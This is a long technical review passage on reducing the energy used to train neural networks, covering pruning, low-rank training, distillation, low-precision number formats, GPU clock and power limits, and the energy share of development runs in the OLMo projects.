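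Regular patterns of zeros work better. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can multiply matrices up to twice as fast if two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and the H100's higher advertised speed assumes this pattern. In training, it speeds up at most two of the three matrix multiplications per layer, because the one that computes the parameters' gradient doesn't use the parameters. Even if both run twice as fast, the arithmetic still takes two thirds of the original time. To speed up both, the zeros must also fit the pattern when the backward pass transposes the matrix.

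Structured pruning removes whole channels or units, which leaves a smaller dense network that any chip can run faster. Analog Devices used a tool that physically removes these parts from a speech-denoising network, which cut the multiplications in its convolutional layers by 25–30% without hurting performance. PyTorch's built-in pruning only multiplies the parameters by a mask of ones and zeros, so the network still performs all its original operations plus the masking. The mask keeps pruned parameters at zero during further training, when ordinary optimiser updates could otherwise make them nonzero again (*ONG*, 2025).

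### Nine compressed image classifiers

In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) tested whether compressing pretrained networks reduces the electricity used to train them further. They used nine image classifiers with 8 to 138 million parameters: AlexNet, four sizes of ResNet, InceptionV3, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt-Base. They retrained each on ImageNet using two NVIDIA T4 GPUs, first uncompressed and then after each of three kinds of compression.

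For pruning, the researchers used PyTorch's built-in function to zero the smallest parameters across the whole network. For low-rank factorisation, they replaced each layer's matrix with a product of smaller ones. Steganographic capacity reduction, named after the practice of hiding messages in data, overwrites the last bits of every 32-bit parameter with zeros and then stores the parameters in less space. In each case, they compressed the network until accuracy fell by about 1%, then retrained it with the same settings. They used early stopping with a patience of three epochs, ignoring improvements in validation loss below 0.05.

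The accuracy changes in this table are relative to the baselines that Mei and Stamp list for the third technique.

| Technique | Size reduction | Average accuracy change | Largest loss | Retraining energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 27–61% | −0.9 points | −3.9 (VGG16) | Usually similar or higher |
| Low-rank factorisation | 18–43% | −1.2 points | −4.6 (ResNet18) | Usually similar or higher |
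| Fewer bits per parameter | 56–75% | −0.2 points | −1.3 (ResNet18) | More than halved for six of nine |

Compressed networks generally needed more epochs than the originals to reach the same accuracy, and pruned networks tended to need the most. Cutting energy per epoch by 10% reduces total energy use only if the number of epochs rises by less than 11%. For example, if a baseline takes 10 epochs at 1 kWh each and a pruned version takes 12 epochs at 0.9 kWh each, the pruned version uses 10.8 kWh instead of 10. Networks with fewer bits per parameter sometimes needed extra epochs too, but they used so much less energy per epoch that they still saved a large amount overall.

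One would expect pruning to do poorly with this software, because masking parameters doesn't reduce the work. The T4 also cannot exploit zeros, even in the regular pattern. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about structured pruning. Low-rank factorisation can reduce the arithmetic, but it turns one matrix multiplication into two smaller ones, which use a GPU less efficiently.

Zeroing the last bits of a number doesn't save energy by itself either, because hardware still processes all 32 bits of a 32-bit number that ends in zeros. The large saving probably came from retraining in a shorter number format, which developers can do without this kind of compression.

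The stopping rule also makes the epoch counts unreliable, because one late improvement in validation loss can keep a run going for several more epochs, which matters a lot in a short run. The accuracies are uncertain too. Mei and Stamp give AlexNet's baseline as both 51% and 61%, and ResNet101's as both 74% and 81%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

All of this energy is in addition to what the networks' original developers spent. Searching for the right amount of pruning takes more energy still. Mei and Stamp raised the pruning rate one percentage point at a time, which means about 61 tests for VGG16. If each test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the tests together took as many operations as 0.8 of a training epoch.

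### Low-rank weights: memory or arithmetic?

A low-rank method writes a matrix W with m rows and n columns as a product of two thin ones:

**W = AB, where A is m × r and B is r × n**

Low-rank training replaces an m × n weight matrix with the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, where r is the rank. The full matrix has mn parameters and the pair has r(m + n), so the pair is smaller if r is below mn/(m + n).

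*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the parameter counts for one matrix in Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns. The full matrix has 45,088,768 parameters, and a pair of low-rank matrices with rank 4 has 60,416, about 1/750 as many. The pair is smaller than the full matrix at any rank below 2,985.

The savings depend on what the thin matrices replace. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to fine-tune language models, keeps W frozen, adds the thin pair A and B to it, and trains only that pair. The network therefore has more parameters than before. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), LoRA cut the trainable parameters of a small motion-recognition network from 2.21 million to 0.43 million but raised the total to 2.64 million.

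Pretraining needs larger changes to the weights than a small adapter allows. ReLoRA trains adapters from the start, but regularly merges them into W and begins new ones, so that their combined change has a higher rank. GaLore trains all of W without adapters, but compresses the gradient before the optimiser processes it, so the optimiser's running averages take up less memory. Other methods drop W and train only the pair of thin matrices.

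The table compares these methods on the same Llama matrix, counting 2 operations per parameter for each of the three multiplications in training. The optimiser column includes the matrix that GaLore uses to compress the gradient. All numbers are in millions.

| Method | Stored parameters | Optimiser's stored numbers | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training with AdamW | 45.1 | 90.2 | 271 |
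| LoRA, rank 4 | 45.1 | 0.1 | 181 |
| GaLore, rank 1,024 | 45.1 | 26.7 | 271 |
| ReLoRA, rank 1,024 | 60.6 | 30.9 | 273 |
| Thin pair only, rank 1,024 | 15.5 | 30.9 | 93 |

GaLore needs 70% less optimiser memory than AdamW but does slightly more arithmetic, because it compresses the gradient and expands the update at each step. It can therefore save energy only indirectly, for example by letting a model train on fewer GPUs.

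LoRA cuts the arithmetic of training by at most a third, because it skips only the calculation of the gradient for the frozen weights W. The computer still has to run the data forward through W and pass the gradient back through it to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Training 0.1% of the parameters therefore takes more than 0.1% of the energy.

### Does LoRA save energy in practice?

LoRA often fails to deliver even the saving of a third. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (Ko, 2025) timed the forward and backward passes of three language models with 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters on an A100. The passes took 11% to 47% longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes this to the adapters' small multiplications, which the GPU has to run as separate steps. These timings leave out the optimiser's update, which is much quicker with LoRA. For the largest model, the update in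 full fine-tuning would take perhaps 20 to 30 milliseconds, about half of the 45 milliseconds by which LoRA was slower on the shorter texts.

The survey cites a test in which LoRA was 1.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. LoRA does a third less arithmetic, which can explain a speedup of at most 1.5 times. The rest probably comes from its lower memory use. LoRA needed 23 gigabytes, which fit on the 24-gigabyte GPU, but full fine-tuning needed about 60, so the computer must have kept part of the data elsewhere. On a GPU with more memory, the speedup would probably be smaller.

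Direct energy measurements are mixed as well. In *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026), fully fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one task took 366 watt-hours, while LoRA took 210 and was more accurate (76.0% against 73.9%). On another task, full fine-tuning was most accurate for that model. *EURO-5K* (2026) found no difference in energy use for BERT because the adapters made training take longer. Both methods used 65 to 76 watt-hours for five runs.

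LoRA's savings also depend on the length of the run. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared the best full and LoRA training runs for three types of model. LoRA used fewer GPU-hours for the mixture-of-experts model, with slightly better accuracy. It used more for the standard language model because its best run was longer. For the model with separate parts for reading and writing text, LoRA used fewer GPU-hours but reached only about half the accuracy of full training.

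Stopping the backward pass early is a more dependable way to save work. Ko fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with PaCA, which trains a few columns of each existing matrix and needs no adapters.

| Method | Training time | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 45.9% |
| LoRA | 7 h 17 min | 52.2% |
| PaCA, all layers | 6 h 4 min | 52.0% |
| PaCA, top three quarters of layers | 5 h 16 min | 52.0% |
| PaCA, top half of layers | 4 h 19 min | 47.1% |

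Freezing the bottom quarter of the layers cut training time by 28% compared with LoRA, with almost no loss of accuracy. Freezing the bottom half cut it by 41% but lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Each result seems to come from a single run, and Ko measured time, not energy.

### Low-rank pretraining

Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, pretrained models of 60 to 350 million parameters with full-rank training and five low-rank methods. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. At 350 million parameters, full-rank training reached 19.4 and GaLore 19.9. CoLA, which replaces each matrix with two thin matrices and a nonlinear step between them, reached 19.6. SLTrain, which adds a sparse matrix to the thin pair, reached 20.6. ReLoRA reached 30.0, but the team left out the ordinary training it usually starts with.

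GaLore's perplexity corresponds to a loss 0.022 higher than that of full-rank training. Full-rank training could reach GaLore's loss with roughly 11% fewer tokens, according to the formula refitted to Hoffmann's data. GaLore would therefore use more energy to reach the same loss on a GPU with enough memory for both. CoLA has a better chance of saving energy because its loss was even closer to that of full-rank training and it does less arithmetic per token.

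Fira, which extends GaLore, reached a perplexity of 17.4, well below that of full-rank training. Taken at face value, this result implies that full-rank training would need almost twice the data to catch up, a bigger advantage than any optimiser showed over well-tuned AdamW in Wen's tests. A poorly tuned baseline is the likelier explanation, because the team took each method's settings from earlier papers and ran each method once. The ranking also changed on practical tests, where CoLA led in several categories at the two larger model sizes, although Fira had the lowest perplexity throughout.

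Training only the thin pair tends to be unstable. A can double and B halve without changing their product, so nothing keeps either in check, and the updates to W can become far too large. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, measured updates 10 to 30 times as large as in ordinary training. Their method, Spectron, orthogonalises the updates to A and B as Muon does, then sets their size to

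**η / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1)**

where η is the learning rate and ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. This keeps the resulting change to W no larger than η. On a 454-million-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 14.6 with AdamW to 12.1.

That model matched the loss of a dense model with 780 million parameters, but it used the same number of training FLOPs because it processed more tokens, with fewer operations per token. The benefit is a model that is 42% smaller at inference. Training took longer in Janson's implementation because the GPU had to run two small multiplications instead of one large one, so it probably also used more energy.

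A developer who wants a smaller model can also train a small dense one for longer. By the refitted formula, a dense model with 454 million parameters would need about 10% more compute than the 780-million-parameter model to reach the same loss. If that is right, the low-rank design uses about a tenth less compute than the small dense model, and slower software could easily cancel that saving.

Newer papers report larger savings, but often relative to other low-rank methods. *MoARa* (2026) gives different parts of the network different ranks. With this change, each of five low-rank methods reached its usual loss in 8% to 28% fewer steps. *LOST* (2025) notes that models pretrained with low-rank weights have consistently done worse than full-rank ones, and adds a sparse matrix to close the gap.

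### Distillation and the teacher's share of the energy

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training tells a language model only which token came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible token, including which wrong answers were nearly right, so the student can learn more from each example. The usual loss is a mixture:

**loss = (1 − λ) × loss on the correct tokens + λ × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities**

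The setting λ determines how strongly the teacher's outputs influence the student's training. In a simpler version of distillation, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text.

Let the student have N_S parameters and train on D_S tokens, and let the teacher have N_T and D_T. The total compute is then

**6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T**

for the student's training, the teacher's forward passes over the student's data, and the teacher's own training. The forward passes alone add N_T/(3N_S) to the student's bill. A teacher twice the student's size adds two thirds, so the student has to reach its target with 40% fewer tokens to break even.

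Saving compute through distillation is much harder when the teacher's training is counted. If the teacher is the 7-billion-parameter model from the example, a student half its size needs about 348 billion tokens to reach the same loss when trained alone. Training the teacher takes 80% as much compute as training that student alone, so distillation would save compute only if the student reached the target loss with fewer than about 41 billion tokens. The developer would also already have a model with that loss, because the teacher reaches it.

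Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this systematically with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their formula for the student's loss has the form

**L_S = L_T + K × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ**

L_T is the teacher's loss. K depends on L_T and on the loss the student would have reached without the teacher, and the other constants have their own fitted values. The teacher's size and training data matter only through L_T. The formula fitted the results to within about 1%, but it always predicts that the student will do slightly worse than its teacher, and a few students in the experiments did better than theirs.

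A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. When the teacher improves beyond some point, the student can no longer imitate its predictions well, and the student's loss rises again. Choosing the largest available teacher may therefore use more energy and produce a worse model.

If the teacher needs no extra compute, distillation beats ordinary training until the student's training compute reaches a threshold, which rises with the student's size; above it, ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train the teacher for a single student, ordinary training gives the lower loss at every compute budget Busbridge's team considered. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the teacher already exists, serves users itself, or teaches several students. These results concern operations and loss on English web text, so they don't give energy use directly.

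Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured that energy for fine-tuning. They used pretrained OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and ran everything on one H100. They measured quality as the share of the teacher's score that a student reached, averaged over five tests.

| Method | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
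|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, energy | 7.0 kWh | 19.5 kWh | 34.6 kWh |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, quality | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Teacher's probabilities, energy | 16.9 kWh | 28.4 kWh | 42.5 kWh |
| Teacher's probabilities, quality | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Teacher's answers, energy | 16.7 kWh | 28.3 kWh | 40.7 kWh |
| Teacher's answers, quality | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The teacher model used about 11 kWh regardless of the student's size, which was more than the smallest student's own training used. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way would have used 15% more energy than distilling the 1-billion-parameter one and produced a far better model.

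These figures exclude the energy used to train the teacher. Training Olmo 3 32B, a later model the same size as the teacher, took more than 100,000 times as much energy as the teacher used here.

Several students can share the teacher's saved outputs. Student training took less energy with distillation, so enough reuse repays the 11 kWh:

**students needed = teacher's energy / energy saved per student**

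With the teacher's probabilities, this gives 10 students at the smallest size (11.0/(6.30 − 5.20)), about 5 at the middle size and 4 at the largest. With the teacher's answers, it gives 11, 6 and between 2 and 3 students for the same sizes.

Only the result for the smallest student compares models of similar quality. Lambert and Luccioni attribute the lower training energy to faster learning from the teacher, but the two larger students also performed clearly worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Training stopped when the validation loss levelled off, so these two may have stopped at a worse point rather than learned faster. Reusing the teacher's outputs more often would not close this gap in quality.

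The averages also obscure differences between tests, and a developer who checked only mathematics would have missed the losses. When the 7-billion-parameter student learned from the teacher's probabilities, its score on school mathematics rose from 74 to 76, but its score fell from 69 to 55 on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and from 70 to 62 on a test of following precise instructions.

Distillation is easier to justify when the student replaces a larger model that people use heavily. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) distilled a 220-million-parameter model that writes short summaries of computer code. Their most efficient student cut the energy needed to process the test set by 90%, from 82.4 to 8.1 kilojoules. Its summaries scored 15% lower on overlap with human-written ones, and the students performed worst on code that used terms specific to particular libraries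 or services.

The 90% figure covers only inference. To find good designs, the team distilled and measured many student models, running the teacher each time because storing its outputs would have taken too much disk space. Each pass through the test set saves 74 kilojoules, so it takes about 48 passes to offset each kilowatt-hour used in that search.

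## How do these savings compare with those from number formats and power limits?

Besides training for less time or training a smaller model, developers can reduce the energy each useful operation takes. They can use number formats with fewer bits, run the chips more slowly, or reduce the time the chips spend idle.

### Numbers in 16, 8 and 4 bits

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its power of two, and fraction bits that place it between that power and the next. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. The common 8-bit formats have either 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits, or 5 and 2. The 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With shorter numbers, the chip moves fewer bits and can do more multiplications at once.

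Most values in training are far too small for the 4-bit format, so the computer first divides each block of neighbouring values by a shared scaling factor. Suppose a block contains 0.012, 0.003 and −0.0009. Without scaling, all three round to zero. Divided by 0.002, they become 6, 1.5 and −0.45, and only the last needs rounding, to −0.5. But if the block also contains 0.12, the factor has to be 0.02, and both 0.003 and −0.0009 round to zero.

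Smaller blocks limit the damage from such outliers. In the MXFP4 format, 32 values share a factor, which must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and more precise factors, plus one factor for the whole matrix. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) adds two protections. A Hadamard transform mixes neighbouring values before rounding, which spreads an outlier across the group. Ordinary rounding would turn a gradient of 0.2 into 0 every time, whereas stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 with 40% probability and into 0 otherwise, so the average stays 0.2.

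Only the matrix multiplications in most of the linear layers use 4 bits. The optimiser keeps its copy of the parameters and its running averages in 32 bits, because a single update is often too small to change a number stored in fewer bits. Attention, normalisation, the output layer and about 15% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay in 16 or 32 bits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) put every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, and training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

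### How much faster is 8-bit training?

A training run gains less from 8-bit numbers than the chip's doubled peak speed suggests, because only part of its time goes to the multiplications that speed up. If that part is a share s and becomes k times as fast, then

**overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)**

In *LoongForge-Embodied* (2026), 8-bit multiplications in a robot-control model ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast, but training as a whole was only 13% faster. By the formula, those multiplications had taken about a quarter of the training time.

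Language models usually gain more. *LLMQ* (2025) reports a speedup of about 50% for sufficiently large models and much less for very small ones. Even 50% is well below the formula's maximum of 83% for a 7-billion-parameter model in which about 91% of the operations used 8 bits.

Training in 8 bits instead of 16 can reduce accuracy very little. *Puro-2B* (2026) compared the two at five model sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter, and found that 8-bit training raised validation loss by 0.003 to 0.004. At 1.7 billion parameters, it was 36% faster, or 34% after allowing for the slightly worse model. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports 7% to 22% less training time with comparable accuracy.

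Training in 8 bits can still go wrong in longer runs. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching an 8-billion-parameter model to 8 bits after about 8 trillion tokens. Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, rose by 26%, and the loss at first rose by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss increased much more, and the developers went back to 16 bits.

### What does 4-bit training cost in accuracy?

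The largest 4-bit training runs have been stable. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the end of training, 7% of its parameters had gradients of exactly zero, which NVIDIA attributes partly to the 4-bit format. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an even larger model.

| Work | Parameters | Tokens | Training or validation loss, compared with longer formats |
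|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | About 1.5% higher than 8-bit |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Less than 0.4% higher than 16-bit branches |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Less than 1.2% higher than 16-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | Less than 0.81% higher than 16-bit |

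NVIDIA got the figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra by copying the model at three points in the main run, training each copy for 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, and measuring how far its loss fell below that of the main run. The figure isn't a comparison with a full 16-bit run, so it wouldn't include any damage that takes more than 74 billion tokens to repair.

The 4-bit and 8-bit models had similar test scores in the 12-billion-parameter comparison, though the 4-bit model was almost three points worse on coding. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%.

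In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured both speed and loss while training an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. The training ran on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, whose peak speed is four times as high in 4 bits as in 16. With NVIDIA's own software and the last four blocks of layers in 16 bits, training was 44% faster than in 16 bits and the final training loss was 0.87% higher. Hu's fastest custom code doubled the speed but raised the loss by 6.53%. Adding a Hadamard transform cut the increase in loss to 2.11% and reduced the speed by less than 2%. The number format doesn't account for all of the speedup, because the 4-bit runs also recomputed fewer intermediate values than the 16-bit run.

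By the formula refitted to Hoffmann's data, 16-bit training could match the loss of the recipe with the 0.87% gap using about 27% fewer tokens. The 4-bit run took 30% less time, so it would save only about 4% of the time needed to reach the same loss. On a fixed set of validation text, however, the gap was 0.3%, which would raise the time saving to about 22%. The recipe with the 2.11% gap even had a lower validation loss than 16-bit training. Hu ran each recipe once and never lowered the learning rate, so it remains uncertain how much 4-bit training saves.

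The same percentage gap matters more in a longer run. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, a 1.2% gap would be equivalent to losing about half the data. Much of the gap seems to be reversible, though, and NVIDIA recommends switching to 16 bits while the learning rate falls. In Hu's test with NVIDIA's software in every block, 4-bit training was 47% faster. At that speed, switching to 16 bits for the last fifth of the run would reduce the time saving from 32% to 26%.

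Short trials don't reliably show which 4-bit recipe is best. In Agrusa's tests, the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

All these results measure speed rather than energy, but direct energy measurements exist for inference. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that 8-bit models used 27% less GPU energy on average than 16-bit ones. But *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that 8-bit models could use up to 56% more energy when the chip handled only 8 to 16 requests at once. Training batches are usually much larger, so the first result is probably the better guide to training.

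### Why a slower chip can use less energy

A chip's power has two parts. Static power flows whenever the chip is on. Dynamic power comes from the switching of its circuits and is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage. A slower clock also allows a lower voltage, so dynamic power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency. If f is the clock speed as a share of its maximum and the work is limited by arithmetic, a step takes 1/f times as long and uses

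**energy per step ∝ S/f + C × f²**

where S is the static power and C the dynamic power at full speed. Slowing the clock shrinks the second term and enlarges the first. The GPU's energy is lowest when dynamic power has fallen to half of static power.

*Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that static power accounted for about 20% of the energy that 16 A100s used in training. The table applies that 20% to a chip that draws 600 watts at full speed. The last column adds 200 watts for the chip's share of the server.

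| Clock speed | Time per step | GPU energy | GPU and server energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 111% | 87% | 93% |
| 80% | 125% | 76% | 88% |
| 70% | 143% | 68% | 87% |
| 50% | 200% | 60% | 95% |
| 30% | 333% | 74% | 139% |

Halving the clock speed looks best for the GPU alone, but the best setting for the whole machine is about 70% of full speed. Real chips can't lower their voltage indefinitely, so the savings at low speeds would be smaller than in the table, but work that is waiting for memory also slows down less.

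A developer can fix the clock speed directly or set a power limit, which makes the chip slow down whenever it would exceed the limit. A limit above the chip's normal draw has no effect, but one far below it can sharply reduce both speed and energy efficiency. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), recent NVIDIA GPUs answering one request at a time drew about 420 watts each. A 400-watt limit didn't slow them down, but a 300-watt limit cut their speed by a factor of 3.1 and raised the energy per token to 2.5 times its value at 400 watts. These measurements were for inference, but too low a limit could have a similar effect on training.

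### Energy saved and time added

The best-known figures for simple power limits are second-hand. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) reports that limiting GPUs to 90% of peak power at a supercomputing centre saved 12–15% of the energy for 3% more time. This appears to be work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because using 10% less power for 3% more time saves at most about 7%. The real limit was probably lower than 90%. Vijay Gadepally of the same laboratory told El Español (2026) that AI could use up to 30% less energy without losing performance, but he was speaking about AI in general.

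Makin and Maliakkal also attribute energy savings of over 50% to Zeus, a tool that adjusts both a GPU's power limit and the batch size, so the savings don't come from the power limit alone.

Large runs can save energy with less slowdown, because many of their chips finish early and wait. In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the network's layers and passes its results to the next group, and the groups rarely take exactly the same time. *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training* (Chung, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents Perseus, which measures each computation at different clock speeds and slows down those that can take longer without delaying the training step.

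Reinforcement learning involves even more waiting. A language model generates answers, a program scores them, and the model trains on the results. Generation and training often run on separate GPUs that take turns, and by default the waiting GPUs stay near their top clock speed. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) tested lower clock speeds for each stage on up to 80 GPUs. In the overlapping setup, generation continues while the model trains on earlier answers.

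| Method | Chips | GPU energy saved | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseus, five models | A100 | 3–13% | 0.1–2.3% |
| Perseus, five models | A40 | 16–29% | 0–0.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, stages share GPUs | H100, GB200 | 5–12% | 0.7–1.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, separate GPUs taking turns | H100 | 24–28% | 0.4–1.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, separate GPUs taking turns | GB200 | 13–14% | 0.4–0.5% |
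| Reinforcement learning, stages overlap | H100 | 20–22% | −1.5% to 1.8% |

Sharma and colleagues picked these settings from a sweep of many. Their automatic controller, which has to find good settings during the run, saved up to 16.9%. The often-quoted 30% saving for Perseus comes from a simulation of 1,024 GPUs in which one slow pipeline held up the rest. In the same simulations without a slow pipeline, Perseus saved 2% to 15%.

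### What waiting costs in large runs

The main training run of Olmo 3 7B shows the scale of the loss. Its H100s drew nearly 90% of their rated power at about 30% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 15% less GPU energy, even if the chips had drawn their full rated power. Waiting for other chips caused only part of that loss, since slow memory also lowers utilisation.

Splitting a training job among more chips usually makes them spend more time waiting. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* reports that moving FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting model, from 4 H100s to 16 with the same total batch size cut the training time from 105 hours to 32 but raised the energy use from 116 to 145 kWh. Average power per GPU stayed at around 275–280 watts, so the extra energy came almost entirely from extra GPU-hours. A developer who can wait about three more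 days can therefore save 20% of the energy by using 4 GPUs instead of 16.

Better scheduling can save energy by reducing waiting, without slowing training. Wu's team divided each GPU's processing units between arithmetic and communication. Assigning too few units to communication left the rest of the chip idle until the data arrived, while assigning too many slowed the arithmetic. For one layer on four A100s, the best division and timing cut energy by 24% and time by 12% compared with a standard training program, with no change in clock speed. For complete training steps, the team's system, Kareus, also adjusts the clock speed, and it used up to 28% less energy than Perseus in the same time.

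### When savings multiply and when they interfere

Energy is a product of factors, so the fractions left after independent savings multiply. A method that needs 15% less energy because it takes fewer steps, an 8-bit format that saves 26%, and clock control that saves 10% would together leave 0.85 × 0.74 × 0.90, or 57%, of the original energy. The combined saving is therefore 43%, less than the 51% you get by adding them.

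Clock control is the most nearly independent of the other methods. The chip does the same arithmetic at a different speed, so the number of steps and the accuracy stay the same as long as the order of the work doesn't change. Number formats are less independent because they speed up small models less, and training needs more tokens to make up for any rise in loss.

Lower-precision formats can also reduce an optimiser's advantage. Suppose Muon adds 15% to the time of a 16-bit step, and an 8-bit format makes everything except Muon's own work 36% faster. Muon then adds about 20% to the time of the 8-bit step, so it has to save 17% of the steps to break even instead of 13%.

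When two methods reduce the same waste, their savings overlap. On 16 A100s, Wu's team measured the energy per step with an ordinary program, with Perseus, and with nanobatching, which splits each batch in two so that one half can compute while the other communicates.

| Method | Seconds per step | Joules per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 5.60 | 26,745 | |
| Nanobatching | 5.31 | 26,541 | 0.8% |
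| Perseus | 5.60 | 24,905 | 6.9% |
| Both | 5.37 | 24,889 | 6.9% |

Combining them saved no more energy than Perseus alone, although it made the step 4% shorter. At slower clock speeds, the remaining waiting also uses relatively more energy, because static power doesn't fall with clock speed. For the 600-watt chip above, static power is 20% of the total at full speed and 42% at 70% speed.

### Comparing the methods

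For small energy savings, changing the number format or limiting power raises the loss less than training on less data does. The 8-bit format in *Puro-2B* would cut energy by about 26% at equal power, and it raised the loss by less than 0.004. Saving the same 26% by training that model on fewer tokens would raise its loss by about 0.035, roughly ten times as much. But these methods can't match the several-fold saving from using a mixture-of-experts model or shrinking a network that was far too large for its task.

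The table gives time savings where nobody measured energy. The measured savings for clock control cover only the GPUs.

| Method | Typical saving | Accuracy cost | Scale tested | Joules measured in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 7–33% of time | Loss up by under 0.004 in short runs; one long run went back to 16 bits | Up to 8 billion parameters | No |
| 4-bit numbers | 30–50% of time, less at equal loss | Loss up by about 0.4–1.5% in the largest runs, up to 6.5% in others | Speed: 8 billion parameters; loss: 550 billion | No |
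| Power limit on every chip | 12–15%, second-hand | None expected | One supercomputing centre | Reportedly |
| Slowing computations that would otherwise wait (Perseus) | 3–29% | None expected | 1.3 to 3 billion parameters | Yes |
| Clock control in reinforcement learning | 5–28% | None expected when stages take turns | 30 and 49 billion parameters, up to 80 GPUs | Yes |
| 4 GPUs instead of 16 | 20%, for over three times the running time | None expected at the same batch size | One weather model | Yes |

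## Does cheaper training lower total energy use?

Halving the energy of one training run doesn't halve a developer's total energy use, because developers run many experiments before the final run and the finished model uses energy every time someone uses it. Lower training costs may also lead developers to train larger models, or more of them.

### Experiments and failed runs

The Allen Institute for AI has logged the energy used by two whole projects. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier one, a set of OLMo models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. The final runs used 913 MWh. Another 459 MWh went to 813 development runs, which included failures, hyperparameter searches and tests of data mixtures. Development took a third of the total, or 40% if it also includes six unreleased models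 that the institute trained for internal experiments. These figures cover the GPUs and the building's overhead but not the rest of each server.

The share was much larger for the later Olmo 3 models. The table converts the emissions that Morrison and colleagues reported into energy, using their figure of 0.332 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh.

| Part of the Olmo 3 project | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
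| Final runs | 1.9 GWh | 16% |
| Development | 8.3 GWh | 68% |
| Generating training data with other models | 2.0 GWh | 17% |

Halving the energy of the final runs would have cut the project's total energy use by 8%. A 15% saving from Muon on the main run of the 7-billion-parameter model would have been 46 MWh, or 0.4% of the total. A method can save far more if it works equally well in development runs. Halving the energy of every final and development run would have cut the total by 42%.

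Morrison's team attribute the growth in development to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. The extra stages explain only part of the growth, because even within pretraining, development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours, compared with 41% for the whole of the earlier project. The Olmo 3 paper also overstates the earlier share, giving it as about 50% of total compute. In the earlier tables, development used 50% as much energy as the final runs, which makes it a third of the total.

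In their 2022 study of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat also counted the power the cluster used while idle and the emissions from making the hardware. For Olmo 3, manufacturing accounts for about 4% of the estimated emissions, but this figure is rough because GPU makers don't publish the data.

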